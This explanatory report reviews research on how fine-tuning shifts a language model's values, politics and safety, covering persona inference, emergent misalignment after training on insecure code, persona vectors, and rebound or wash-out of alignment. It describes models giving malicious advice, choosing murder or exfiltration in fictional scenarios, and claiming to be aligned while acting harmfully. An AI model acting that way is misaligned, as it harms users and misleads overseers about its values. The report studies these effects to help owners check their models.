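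The models then judged posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The scores below rise as a model's verdicts move toward those expected of someone who cares less about the value.

| Value lowered in training | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
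| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |

Most values carried over to some extent, but the amount varied widely between models. Conformity did not carry over as expected in any of the three. The models learned to rate it lower in the survey, but their verdicts did not shift accordingly. Nie and colleagues suggest that descriptions of actions carry over better than descriptions of restraint or deference, and conformity is largely about restraint and deference. On average, DPO and direct changes to the models' internal activity had much smaller effects than SFT with the same survey material.

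The test is imperfect because GPT-4o labeled each quarrel with the value involved and the expected verdict. Two people checked a tenth of these labels and found them mostly reasonable. Even so, the result for conformity points to a risk in training a model on statements of belief. The family could train its model to say that children needn't obey their elders, and then find that it still rules for the grandfather in an argument.

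### How an owner can check for framings

An owner can detect omissions more reliably by writing down the relevant facts before reading the answers. Yang and colleagues did this for each of their pictures. For a disputed election, the family might list five facts that any fair account should include, then count how many appear in the starting model's answers and how many in the fine-tuned model's. An account that left out the court ruling would lose a point even if it sounded balanced.

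Missing facts aren't proof of a slant, though. In Yang and colleagues' data, 85% of replies left something out or got something wrong, usually because the model had given a short or vague description. Among these faulty replies, 57% of those with state-aligned framing contained invented or relabelled facts, compared with 13% of the rest. The owner should therefore check separately for false or euphemistic descriptions, and include some uncontroversial subjects to see how much the model normally omits.

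The form of the question matters as much as the scoring. When Yang and colleagues named a subject in words, 36.5% of replies had state-aligned framing, compared with 9.8% when they showed a picture of the same subject. The owner should ask direct questions in every language people will use with the model, and also test it on the tasks it will perform. The chemicals firm, for example, might check whether a model built on Qwen writes "Taiwan Province" on a customer's shipping label.

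## Opinions and traits the corpus never stated

A fine-tuned model can express opinions on subjects that its corpus never mentions. GPT-4.1 did this after Graham and colleagues trained it on one-sided economics answers. A model fine-tuned on a family's chat could therefore end up with political views even if the family never discusses politics there.

### Inferring a speaker from the text

The most common explanation starts with pretraining, where a model has to learn which traits tend to occur together in order to predict text by millions of people. A writer who complains about red tape in one paragraph is more likely than average to favour lower taxes in the next, so a model that has learned this will predict the next paragraph better.

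Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that assistant training selects and refines one character from the many that a pretrained model can imitate. Further training changes that character. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Training on the reply should make the assistant more like the character who would give it, even in conversations about other subjects.

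The reasoning resembles Bayes' rule:

odds on a speaker after = odds before × (chance that this speaker gives the reply / chance that the alternative does)

Suppose the odds are 1 to 9 that the assistant is a free-market economist rather than a neutral adviser. If the economist is twice as likely as the adviser to give each training answer, one answer raises the odds to 2 to 9. Five answers raise them to 32 to 9, which is a 78% chance. So a set of mild, respectable answers can point strongly to one kind of writer even if no single answer does.

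Training makes the answers in the corpus more probable without literally performing this calculation. A general change of character may be the easiest way to make them more probable. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites research that makes this argument about harmful training data, where the optimiser finds a broad change more easily than a narrow one.

Training on tax could instead move opinions on policing simply because both depend on the same general political neurons, without the model representing a kind of speaker. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* identified about 4.35% of all neurons as such neurons, but freezing them while training on openly political answers reduced the spread to other topics by only 20% on average. The two explanations are compatible, because the shared neurons could be part of how a model represents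 a kind of speaker.

### Training on respectable answers

Graham and colleagues wrote 200 economics questions, such as what determines the best tax base. They had Claude answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view, in academic prose that never mentioned parties or politicians. They checked that the answers were factually defensible, and all three sets passed OpenAI's moderation. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set.

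They tested the copies with open questions on ten other subjects, from criminal justice to cultural taste. GPT-4.1 scored each answer's stance from 0 (right-leaning) to 1 (left-leaning). The shift is the fine-tuned model's mean score minus the starting model's.

The starting model averaged about 0.58. The right-leaning answers lowered this by 0.19, to about 0.39, and the left-leaning ones raised it by 0.17, to about 0.75. The model's accuracy on school maths problems changed by less than a percentage point.

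The researchers repeated the experiment with material closer to what a business might use, and with questions and answers that think tanks had published.

| Training set | Examples | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, right-leaning | 200 | −0.19 |
| Economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.17 |
| Practical finance, right-leaning | 62 | −0.14 |
| Practical finance, left-leaning | 62 | +0.13 |
| Workplace policy | 50 | +0.15 |
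| Right-leaning think tanks | 147 | −0.07 |
| Left-leaning think tanks | 92 | +0.11 |

The workplace-policy set is the most worrying for a firm. It gave advice on topics such as hiring, performance reviews and office attendance, in the voice of a consultant who looks for systemic causes and puts the affected employee first. Many companies would be happy to publish such advice. Fine-tuning on this set produced 90% as large a shift as the left-leaning economics set did, with a quarter as many examples.

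People wrote the think-tank answers, so the effect doesn't depend on text from another model. But these sets were openly political, and the left-leaning one covered some of the topics in the test.

The shifts extended to everyday matters. Answers about consumer preferences moved by −0.18 after the right-leaning economics set and +0.16 after the left-leaning one, whereas answers to questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious moved by at most 0.05. The researchers also asked the models to choose between turning left or right, or stirring clockwise or anticlockwise. The starting model picked the "right" option 47% of the time, compared with 54% after right-leaning economics and 42% after left-leaning economics. Favouring free markets presumably doesn't make people stir clockwise, so this result looks more like an association between words than the beliefs of an imagined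 speaker.

### The effect of tone

Rewriting the economics answers in a standard assistant's voice, with the arguments unchanged, made the shifts smaller. When the researchers averaged five answers to each question, the right-leaning set's shift fell from −0.20 to −0.13 and the left-leaning set's from +0.20 to +0.16. This fits the persona explanation, because the original academic voice provided extra evidence about the speaker.

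The tone of accurate training answers also affected how models behaved. Graham and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on 100 food safety answers written in a scientific tone, and another on answers that sounded like a wellness magazine. They then presented the original and both trained copies with 40 dangerous delusions or plans, such as stopping insulin, and scored how firmly each pushed back, from 0 to 1. The original scored 0.74, the copy trained on scientific answers 0.82, and the copy trained on wellness-style answers 0.58.

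Training on 50 pieces of sales advice for food supplements lowered the score to 0.59, even though every claim in them had some research support. If the chemicals firm's corpus includes cheerful sales copy, the firm needs to know what the model tells a customer who plans to treat an illness with bleach.

Leading questions produced the most extreme outputs. Some right-leaning models defended claims about race and intelligence, and the left-leaning economics model argued that redistributing power typically requires violence or the threat of it. These outputs are weaker evidence of an acquired ideology than they seem, because on prompts that invited extreme right-wing views, the balanced economics set raised the extremity score from 0.09 to 0.28, as much as the right-leaning set did. All three economics sets also raised the score on both the right-wing and the left-wing prompts. Some of the increase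 probably came from a general loss of caution, like the loss of refusals after training on harmless data.

### Previewing the shift with a prompt

An owner can preview the effects of fine-tuning by putting a few training examples in a prompt, which researchers call few-shot prompting. Graham and colleagues gave the starting model five examples and told it to keep the same perspective and values on every topic.

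On new economics questions, the prompt produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. The right-leaning set moved the model by −0.21 when prompted and −0.26 when fine-tuned, and the left-leaning set moved it by +0.17 and +0.24. On other subjects, the left-leaning examples moved the model by +0.13 to +0.19 in the prompt and by +0.17 to +0.25 through fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that prompting shows in advance which direction fine-tuning will move the model, and that fine-tuning moves it further.

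The right-leaning set fits that conclusion badly. Fine-tuning moved the model to the right on every other subject, by 0.13 to 0.32, but the prompt moved it by no more than 0.08 in either direction. A shift in a preview is therefore a useful warning to the owner, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that fine-tuning won't cause a shift.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the prompt contained five examples and the fine-tuned model learned from 200. More examples provide more evidence about the speaker, so a longer prompt might have closed some of the gap.

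### How well the result holds up

GPT-4.1 judged answers from fine-tuned copies of itself, which is a weakness. Three other judge models largely agreed with it about which answers had moved and in which direction. They disagreed about the size of the shifts, which ranged from −0.14 to −0.21 for the right-leaning economics set and from +0.15 to +0.24 for the left-leaning set.

Graham and colleagues also used tests that need no judge and repeated the main experiment on Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model. In the table, OpinionsQA is a set of 1,506 questions from American opinion surveys. Its score is how closely the model's answers match Democrats' answers minus how closely they match Republicans'.

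| Test | Before training | Right-leaning economics | Balanced economics | Left-leaning economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning option chosen, 159 questions | 70% | 42% | 59% | 86% |
| OpinionsQA score | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| Political Compass, economic score (lower is further left) | −8.4 | −4.0 | −3.5 | −10.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B, judge's score (higher is further left) | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

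On every test, the model shifted toward the political leaning of the set it was fine-tuned on. The changes on OpinionsQA were small on average but varied by topic. On one set of questions about guns, the model scored +0.21 after fine-tuning on left-leaning economics and −0.03 after right-leaning economics, while the two scores on trust in science were almost identical.

On the Political Compass, the balanced economics set moved Gemma-3 further right than the right-leaning set did. The starting models leaned left, so almost any training that weakened their usual answers could have moved them towards the centre. Some of the apparent shift to the right may therefore be a loss of that original leaning. This can't fully explain the shift in GPT-4.1, because the right-leaning set moved it much further right than the balanced set did on the forced-choice questions. The shift to the left is clearer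 evidence, because it took the models further from the centre.

Mixing in an equal number of general requests answered by the original GPT-4.1, a form of replay, reduced both shifts but did not eliminate them. The left-leaning shift shrank from +0.20 to +0.10 and remained significant on all ten subjects, while the right-leaning shift shrank from −0.20 to −0.02 and remained significant on two. An owner with a left-leaning corpus would therefore still see half the shift.

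### When the political content made no difference

The conclusion of *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these results. In the Political Compass test, a person rates how strongly they agree with 62 statements and receives an economic and a social score, each from −10 to +10. The researchers trained four small open models on eight datasets, one political and one neutral (such as film reviews or mathematics) for each of four tasks: classification, conversation, answering questions and summarising. They ran 2,693 tests with varied prompts and settings.

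Fine-tuning changed the models' social and economic scores, but political data did not change them more often than neutral data did. In the 16 combinations of model and task, neutral data changed the social score significantly 15 times and political data 13 times. Each changed the economic score 11 times. Training on mathematics moved Llama 3 8B's economic score by 3.2 points, while training on political questions and answers moved it by 0.4.

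These counts show only how often the scores moved. The content of a corpus can still affect a model's politics, since the political and neutral versions of a model often ended up with significantly different scores. For example, training Gemma to classify film reviews left its economic score almost unchanged, but training it to classify news articles moved the score by 1.5 points.

The test is also unreliable for language models. Kamal and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt often changed the scores significantly. Training on mathematics could change how a model picks from a list of options without changing what it says in ordinary conversation. The same caution applies to the Political Compass figures for the economics models.

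### Scattered opinions after training on sports teams

Terry (2026) tested persona inference more directly in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, training two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 100 examples each. Every example paired a question about the model's favourite sports team with a team name as the answer. One copy learned to name teams from the American South, and the other teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal.

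He then asked the original and both trained copies nine questions about their support for political causes and parties or their concern about climate change, each answered from 0 to 9. On eight of the nine, the original gave one number a probability of at least 95%. The trained copies spread their probability much more widely, and they resembled each other on most questions. Support for gun rights rose in both copies, but they also supported abortion, so neither had a clear partisan tilt.

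Some individual answers changed a lot. The original almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9, while both copies occasionally answered 1. When Terry asked a copy to explain a 1, it sometimes defended the rating, sometimes argued for marriage equality, and once said it should have answered 9. An average would have hidden much of this, because a model that swings between extremes can have the same mean as one that always answers in the middle.

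Terry suggests that the copies' wider spread of opinions may come from learning to state opinions at all, since the original usually denied having any. It may also be incoherence. Either way, the owner loses some of the developer's neutrality without gaining a consistent point of view.

### Why the results differ

The studies' training data gave very different amounts of evidence about a speaker. In Graham and colleagues' economics sets, every answer leaned the same way. Kamal and colleagues used news articles from the left, right and centre, and the model learned to label them rather than write them. Under Bayes' rule, such mixed evidence about the speaker largely cancels out. A team's name provides hardly any evidence, because people of all political views support Clemson basketball.

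Taste can still carry a political signal if the answers are more detailed. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 100 short answers expressing a preference for country music, and it moved further right on OpinionsQA than any of the economics models did, to −0.06. A matching set favouring hip-hop, pop and indie moved it left, to +0.08. Unlike Terry's examples, many of these answers gave reasons. One recommended songs for children with "lyrics that aren't filthy", and a reader can infer more about the speaker from that than from the name of a band.

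The starting model may matter too. The shifts were much smaller on Gemma-3 than on GPT-4.1, and Kamal and colleagues used models even smaller than Gemma-3. A more capable model may know more about which opinions go together. Nobody has trained the same models on all of these datasets and given them the same tests, so it is unclear how much the data, the model and the measurement each matter.

### Emergent misalignment

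The best-studied related effect is much more alarming, but it comes from training on flawed data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the security flaws. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

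The trained model gave harmful or malicious answers 20% of the time, such as suggesting a hitman to someone tired of her husband, while the original model never did. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% with GPT-4.1, and weaker models showed almost no effect.

The control experiments support the idea that the model infers a speaker. Training on secure code did not produce similar behaviour. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. A programmer who supplies flawed code on request is being helpful, but one who supplies it unasked is probably careless or malicious. Shared weights alone would not easily explain this result, because the insecure code was the same whether or not the user had asked for it.

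Most of the insecure-code models still refused openly harmful requests, so an owner who tested only refusals could miss the broad misalignment. Mixing in good examples can prevent it. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* cites an experiment in which at least 75% of the examples had to be insecure before broad misalignment appeared. It also notes that most of the datasets behind these findings were at least partly synthetic. When other researchers trained models on incorrect answers written by people, the models became broadly misaligned but also tended to become incoherent.

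### Finding a trait inside the model

A persona vector is a direction in a model's hidden state that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery or malice. Researchers can estimate one by comparing the model's internal activity in replies that show the trait with its activity in replies that don't:

persona vector = mean activity with the trait − mean activity without it

Adding the vector while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it. *Knowingly Wrong* reports that, in the research that introduced these vectors, a model's movement along a vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with its later expression of the trait. The same research proposed measuring training data against the vectors to flag suspicious datasets before training. The chemicals firm might one day use this method to check its sales copy for flattery.

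The persona explanation implies that these directions exist before fine-tuning, and several experiments support that. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), a vector for "evil" taken partway through the pretraining of OLMo 3 raised the finished assistant's score for that trait by about 20 points, but vectors from early in pretraining mostly had no reliable effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced the internal features behind emergent misalignment to web documents about villains and domination. Strengthening individual features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

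*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a stronger causal test. The experimenters identified a few such directions in the original model and removed them from its internal activity throughout fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding the directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised its misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

A fine-tuned model may not adopt one consistent character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but identified themselves as aligned AI systems. Asking a fine-tuned model about its values is therefore an unreliable way to check them. Marks and colleagues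 are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains.

Nobody has yet shown that persona vectors cause the political shifts. Graham and colleagues leave that question to future research.

### What an ordinary corpus could do

Emergent misalignment is unlikely to affect most families or firms, because their corpora don't consist mainly of harmful advice. A family chat includes sarcasm, joking threats and lies about birthday presents, but these are scattered among thousands of messages about lifts and dinner. A firm would have more reason to worry if most of its support tickets gave customers dangerous instructions, though the danger to those customers would be more urgent than the effect on its model.

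Purely technical text also seems to have little effect on character. In *Objective Matters* (2026), training Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems caused only modest changes in traits such as narcissism and Machiavellianism. With small or medium amounts of training, most of these changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Adding a KL penalty for departing from the original model almost eliminated the changes. Product manuals should be similarly safe, though the Political Compass results suggest that even neutral text can change how a model answers a questionnaire.

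A consistent slant or voice in the training data is enough to cause the political shifts, even if none of the data is false or harmful, and many private corpora have one. A point of view can spread much further than a formatting habit, which may stay within its subject, as the boxed answers mostly stayed within mathematics. The firm's model could pick up a political leaning from the firm's personnel policies. The firm can check for this by asking the starting and fine-tuned models the same questions about subjects far from its business, with the answer options in both orders. Both orders are needed because right-leaning training also made GPT-4.1 more likely to choose whichever option came first.

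For the family, the main risk is stereotyping. Suppose the aunt loves country music and never writes about immigration. A model trained on her messages could express the views on immigration that it associates with people who write like her. On a German voting-advice questionnaire, Graham and colleagues' country-music model agreed most with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in parliament, matching 89% of its positions. None of these experiments trained on a real person's messages, so nobody knows how often this would happen. But the family can check the model's answers by asking the aunt the same questions, which the researchers could not do.

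## How earlier training persists and returns

When a behaviour disappears from a model's answers after fine-tuning, the model may still be capable of it. Fine-tuning may have erased the behaviour, so the model would have to learn it again from scratch, or only suppressed it, so the model keeps what the behaviour requires but ordinary prompts no longer elicit it. The model may also still compute the old response but give a new one because training has made the new one stronger. In earlier experiments, ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals, which is hard to explain if training had erased them.

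The effects of further training also depend on which earlier model the fine-tuned model drifts back towards. Suppose the family trains its model again on recipes, and the aunt's voice fades. If the model drifts towards the starting model, the disclaimers, tidy lists and refusals will come back. If it drifts towards the pretrained model, it may lose even the refusals that survived the first fine-tuning.

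Old behaviour can also return without further training. Rounding the weights of R1 1776 brought back its censorship, and assigned characters faded over long conversations.

### The theory of elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models are elastic, meaning that alignment stretches a model away from its pretrained state and later training lets it spring back.

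In this argument, training is a form of compression. A compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely text and long codes to unlikely text. The ideal code for a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Training that makes a text more probable also shortens its code, so code length measures how well a model fits a dataset.

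A model of limited size can't fit everything perfectly. If it has to compress several datasets together, it saves most by fitting the largest one well. Ji and colleagues compare this to a region that gives resources to its big city before its villages. The pretraining data D₁ is the city, the alignment data D₂ is a village, and the owner's corpus D₃ is a small newcomer. Their theorem states that, as D₃ grows,

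change in fit to D₂ ≈ constant × (size of D₁ / size of D₂) × change in fit to D₁

It applies when D₃ is much smaller than D₂, and D₂ is much smaller than D₁. Suppose the constant is 1 and a developer used a trillion tokens for pretraining and a billion for alignment, a ratio of 1,000. If the corpus lengthens the code for the pretraining data by 0.0001 bits per token, it lengthens the code for the alignment data by 0.1 bits per token. In the spring analogy, a dataset's size corresponds to the stiffness of its spring. When someone pulls on a stiff spring and a weak one joined end to end, the weak one does nearly all the stretching.

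Ji and colleagues derive two predictions, resistance and rebound. Resistance means that moving a model away from its pretrained state is harder than moving it back. Rebound means that the further alignment has moved a model, the faster it returns when training pushes the other way.

The theorem's assumptions don't match what an owner does. It describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas the family trains on its messages alone, long after the developer has finished with the pretraining data. Nothing in the family's loss rewards the model for fitting that data again. The theorem also assumes that the datasets are independent and share the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution, a choice Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation. Their definitions are also inconsistent. They measure fit as a fixed number minus the code length, so a rise should mean a better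 fit, but they interpret it as a worse one. The theory is therefore more useful for its predictions than as a proof that models must spring back.

### Testing resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues trained three pretrained Llama models on each of three datasets and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained later copies on answers from earlier ones, and earlier copies on answers from later ones. The later copies had a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the difference ranged from negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721) to substantial (0.2268 against 0.3229).

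This fits the prediction but has a simpler explanation. A later copy has already trained on everything that shaped the earlier copy's answers, so it should reproduce them easily even if it has no tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour.

In the rebound experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either safe replies or positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more of the desired training scored better at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. If the models were simply forgetting, those with more of the desired training should have stayed ahead. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers attribute to the models nearing their pretrained state.

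Rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The researchers compared Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and copies of TinyLlama from different points in its pretraining. They also found the effect in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. If the trend continues, the larger models a firm might choose would lose their alignment faster than the small ones used in most experiments.

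But the second stage of these experiments trained the models to do the opposite of the first. Fine-tuning on a family's messages doesn't train a model against the developer's alignment in this way. The experiments therefore show how quickly opposing data can reverse alignment, but not how far unrelated data would reverse it.

### Rebound without a pull from pretraining

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the size of the pretraining data. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient is the model's prediction minus the target. The target part pulls the model towards the new text, while the prediction part lowers the probability of outputs that are currently likely, regardless of what the new text contains. The paper calls the effects of these two parts on alignment the driving force and the rebound force, respectively.

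In the simplest version of their theory,

rebound = −P(aligned) × Σa² + P(unaligned) × Σu²

Here a is the probability of each possible next token among the model's aligned replies, and u is the same probability among its unaligned replies. The sum of squares is large when replies nearly always begin the same way. Suppose 90% of a model's replies are aligned and all of these open with the same token, so Σa² is 1. If the unaligned replies are spread evenly over ten openings, Σu² is 0.1 and the rebound is −0.89. If the aligned replies were also spread evenly over ten openings, the rebound would be −0.08.

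A refusal with one fixed wording should therefore be the easiest to remove. The Llama 2 assistant's refusals fit this description, since nearly all of them opened with the same few words.

Huang and colleagues taught pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B to give safe replies, using four datasets that ranged from a single refusal template to many different styles. They then trained the models on either harmful answers or the everyday instructions in Alpaca. Safety declined faster in models that had learned from the narrower datasets, even when the researchers compared models from the same starting score. The Alpaca result matters most to an owner because Alpaca contains nothing designed to reverse the safety training.

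Rebound can also undo unwanted changes. Models that had become broadly misaligned through narrow training returned to their earlier behaviour after a few steps of training on harmless data.

To look for traces of the first round of training, the researchers then took models whose scores had fallen back to the original level and trained them on the first dataset again. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned, even though they began the new round with nearly the same scores. Evidently, two models can behave alike while one retains much more of its earlier training. Huang and colleagues argue that elasticity alone does not explain this trace.

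They could not calculate the two forces in a full-sized language model, so their experiments show only that models behave as the theory predicts. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning with limited data.

### Drift towards the pretrained model

Direct comparisons with pretrained models give mixed support for the idea that fine-tuned models return to pretrained behavior. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared the probabilities that three Qwen models assigned to each token of a harmful reply. The models were a pretrained model, the assistant made from it, and the same assistant after narrow training had made it misaligned. As the reply became more unethical, the original assistant assigned its tokens lower and lower probabilities, while the other two models assigned them similarly high probabilities.

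That fits a return to the pretrained model, but the fine-tuned model could resemble it on harmful text for other reasons. A model that had adopted a malicious character would also assign such a reply a high probability, and research on emergent misalignment gives some reason to expect a model to adopt one.

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B-it with the models they came from, and found that misalignment rose in some versions and fell in others. In many categories, the variation between versions was larger than the average change. If fine-tuned models do tend to revert towards the pretrained model, the fine-tuning data often outweighs that tendency.

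A pretrained model may also already have some alignment. Huang and colleagues left the pretrained version of Qwen3-8B out of their safety tests because it already showed signs of safety training. A fine-tuned model that drifted towards that version might still refuse some requests.

### Facts that disappear and come back

The clearest evidence that training can hide something without erasing it comes from factual recall. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a small transformer invented biographies, then fine-tuned it only on new people, whose home towns, employers and other details came from a restricted set of answers. When an old fact's answer lay outside that set, recall collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. The old facts never reappeared in training, so those the model recalled again must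 have survived the collapse.

Palit and colleagues divide the change in a fact's logits into two parts:

change = shift common to all the old facts + drift specific to this fact

Suppose the logit for the correct answer, Boston, is 6, and the highest logit among the new answers is 3. If the common shift adds 4 to every new answer's logit, the highest becomes 7 and exceeds Boston's. Subtracting the shift makes Boston the top answer again. But if the fact's own drift has also lowered Boston's logit to 2, subtracting the shift still leaves Boston below the highest new answer. In the small transformer, subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline.

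The shift can also reverse on its own. It helps at first by moving probability towards the right group of answers. Later it obscures the details the model needs to tell the new people apart, so further training reduces it and, as a side effect, makes the old facts readable again.

In OLMo 2 1B, a model with real knowledge of the world, this recovery occurred when the new facts were random employers and cities for invented people, but not when they were about real products. There, the kind of product gives a clue to the manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful. Even with real products, removing the strongest single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, though it also weakened recall of the new ones.

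A firm's part numbers may be arbitrary enough for old knowledge to recover, but facts about a family may not be, because surnames and home towns tend to go together. The experiment did not cover refusals or values. A common shift towards direct answers would look much like earlier experiments in which compliance outweighed refusals, but nobody has shown that the mechanism is the same.

### What happened to compassion taught in midtraining

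Later training can weaken a model's values as well as its knowledge of facts, and the kind of training makes a large difference. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, started with Llama 3.1 8B midtrained on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 general helpfulness examples from Dolly and another on 5,000 coding examples from Magicoder, with the same LoRA settings. Another model then scored the answers on compassion and general moral reasoning.

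| Training after midtraining | Compassion, English | Compassion, other languages | Moral reasoning, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% | 58.0% |
| Helpfulness | 35.7% | 22.9% | 46.4% |
| Coding | 65.2% | 48.6% | 71.9% |

The English compassion test had only 30 questions, and the small gain after coding training was well within chance. The loss after helpfulness training was larger than chance would easily explain, since the midtrained model beat the helpfulness-trained one 24 times and lost once.

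Both fine-tuning datasets were in English, but the loss carried over to other languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Thai. A family that trains only on English messages could therefore change the values its model expresses in Polish. By contrast, political framings differed between Chinese and English prompts, though that research compared languages within a model and did not track what fine-tuning changed.

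Seawell and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to subject matter. They think helpfulness examples draw on the same internal features as values do, while code mostly does not. The datasets also differ in other ways. People wrote Dolly's answers, often briefly, and a model that learns to answer briefly has less room to mention an animal's suffering. The comparison can't separate a loss of compassion from a general change in how the model answers moral questions, because all three versions had the compassion midtraining. The moral reasoning scores suggest that some of the change was general, because they moved in the same direction even though the midtraining had concentrated on animals.

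Reinforcement learning produced the same order. Across all languages, compassion was 15.4% after helpfulness training and 30.3% after coding training, but the two runs differed in their reward models as well as their data.

The researchers also suggest, on weak evidence, that midtrained values go deeper than general moral reasoning. They point out that the coding-trained model's advantage in moral reasoning disappeared when they added Hindi and Malay questions, but much of this change came from the language of the replies. The coding-trained model answered Hindi questions in Hindi 60% of the time, compared with 23% for the other model, and Hindi answers scored worse whichever model wrote them.

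The helpfulness result is more worrying for the family, because everyday messages resemble general conversation more than code and so might disturb values in a similar way.

### Washing out a trained behaviour

Wash-out is the loss of a trained behaviour during later training on unrelated data. De la Fuente and Conmy measured it in two released versions of Qwen3-32B that had learned the philosophy of impermanence, one through SFT alone and the other through midtraining on synthetic documents about the philosophy, followed by SFT. They trained both versions further on general requests with answers written by Qwen itself.

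They measured how far the rate of murder and exfiltration in fictional scenarios returned towards the original model's:

share lost = (current rate − rate after teaching) / (original rate − rate after teaching)

If teaching cut the rate from 40% to 2% and later training raised it to 21%, the model would have lost half of the taught behaviour. At the worst point, the version with SFT alone had lost 88%, and the version with midtraining had lost 39%. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions recovered at the same time, so on ordinary benchmarks alone, the later training would have looked like a pure improvement.

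These results come from single runs. The midtrained version was also trained on more text about the philosophy, so the protection could have come from the amount of training rather than its timing. In separate comparisons, behaviours taught with LoRA survived about as well as those taught by changing all the weights.

The later training used Qwen's own answers, so the loss directly rewarded a return to the starting model. This explains the return without assuming that the model has a built-in tendency to revert. It may also explain why replay had largely erased the new behaviour when the researchers added it only after the main training.

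### Whether teaching a behaviour earlier protects it

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, separated the effect of when a model sees data from the effect of how much it sees. They pretrained small models, trained them further on a subject such as music, and then fine-tuned them on another, such as chemistry. In some runs, they also mixed part of the music data into pretraining.

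When the second stage ran until the models stopped improving, they all fitted the music data about equally well. After the chemistry training, the models that had seen music during pretraining had forgotten less. A test at the end of the developer's training would not have revealed this difference.

The researchers then fixed the total amount of music data. Saving it all for the second stage gave the best fit right after that stage, but moving some of it into pretraining gave the best fit after the chemistry training. Feng and colleagues suggest that early exposure lets a model develop specialised features that later training disturbs less. They used models with 135 million or 1 billion parameters and measured how well the models predicted text, not whether values survived.

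In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to values. They inserted short first-person reflections into about a tenth of the pretraining documents, 51 million in all. Each reflection commented on the document from the point of view of an assistant that follows a written set of principles for its conduct, called a constitution. The reflections appeared throughout pretraining for some models, only in the final stage for others, and not at all for the rest. All the models then received the same assistant training.

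At 3 billion parameters, the models trained on the reflections from the start followed the constitution best and chose fewer risky actions in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Adding the reflections only at the end did not improve choices in those dilemmas. This does not necessarily contradict the protection from midtraining in the wash-out experiment, where later SFT taught the same philosophy directly.

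Minder and colleagues also removed every assistant-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The models with early reflections still cited those articles 21% as often as they did with the full data, while the models without reflections never did, so something learned only in pretraining had carried over to the finished assistant.

They then trained the finished assistants on 60,000 chemistry examples. Scores for values fell in every model, but models with early reflections still scored higher than those without. Refusals declined much more. On one set of direct harmful requests, compliance rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought compliance back to about 2% and largely restored the values scores.

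The researchers conclude that a model's values can be harder to remove by fine-tuning than its refusals. Their measurements give this only qualified support, because they inferred values from the probabilities of multiple-choice options, not from free answers. After the chemistry training, the models could no longer reliably answer with a single letter, so the researchers had to begin the answers for them. Still, a model that starts answering dangerous questions has not necessarily lost its developer's values to the same degree.

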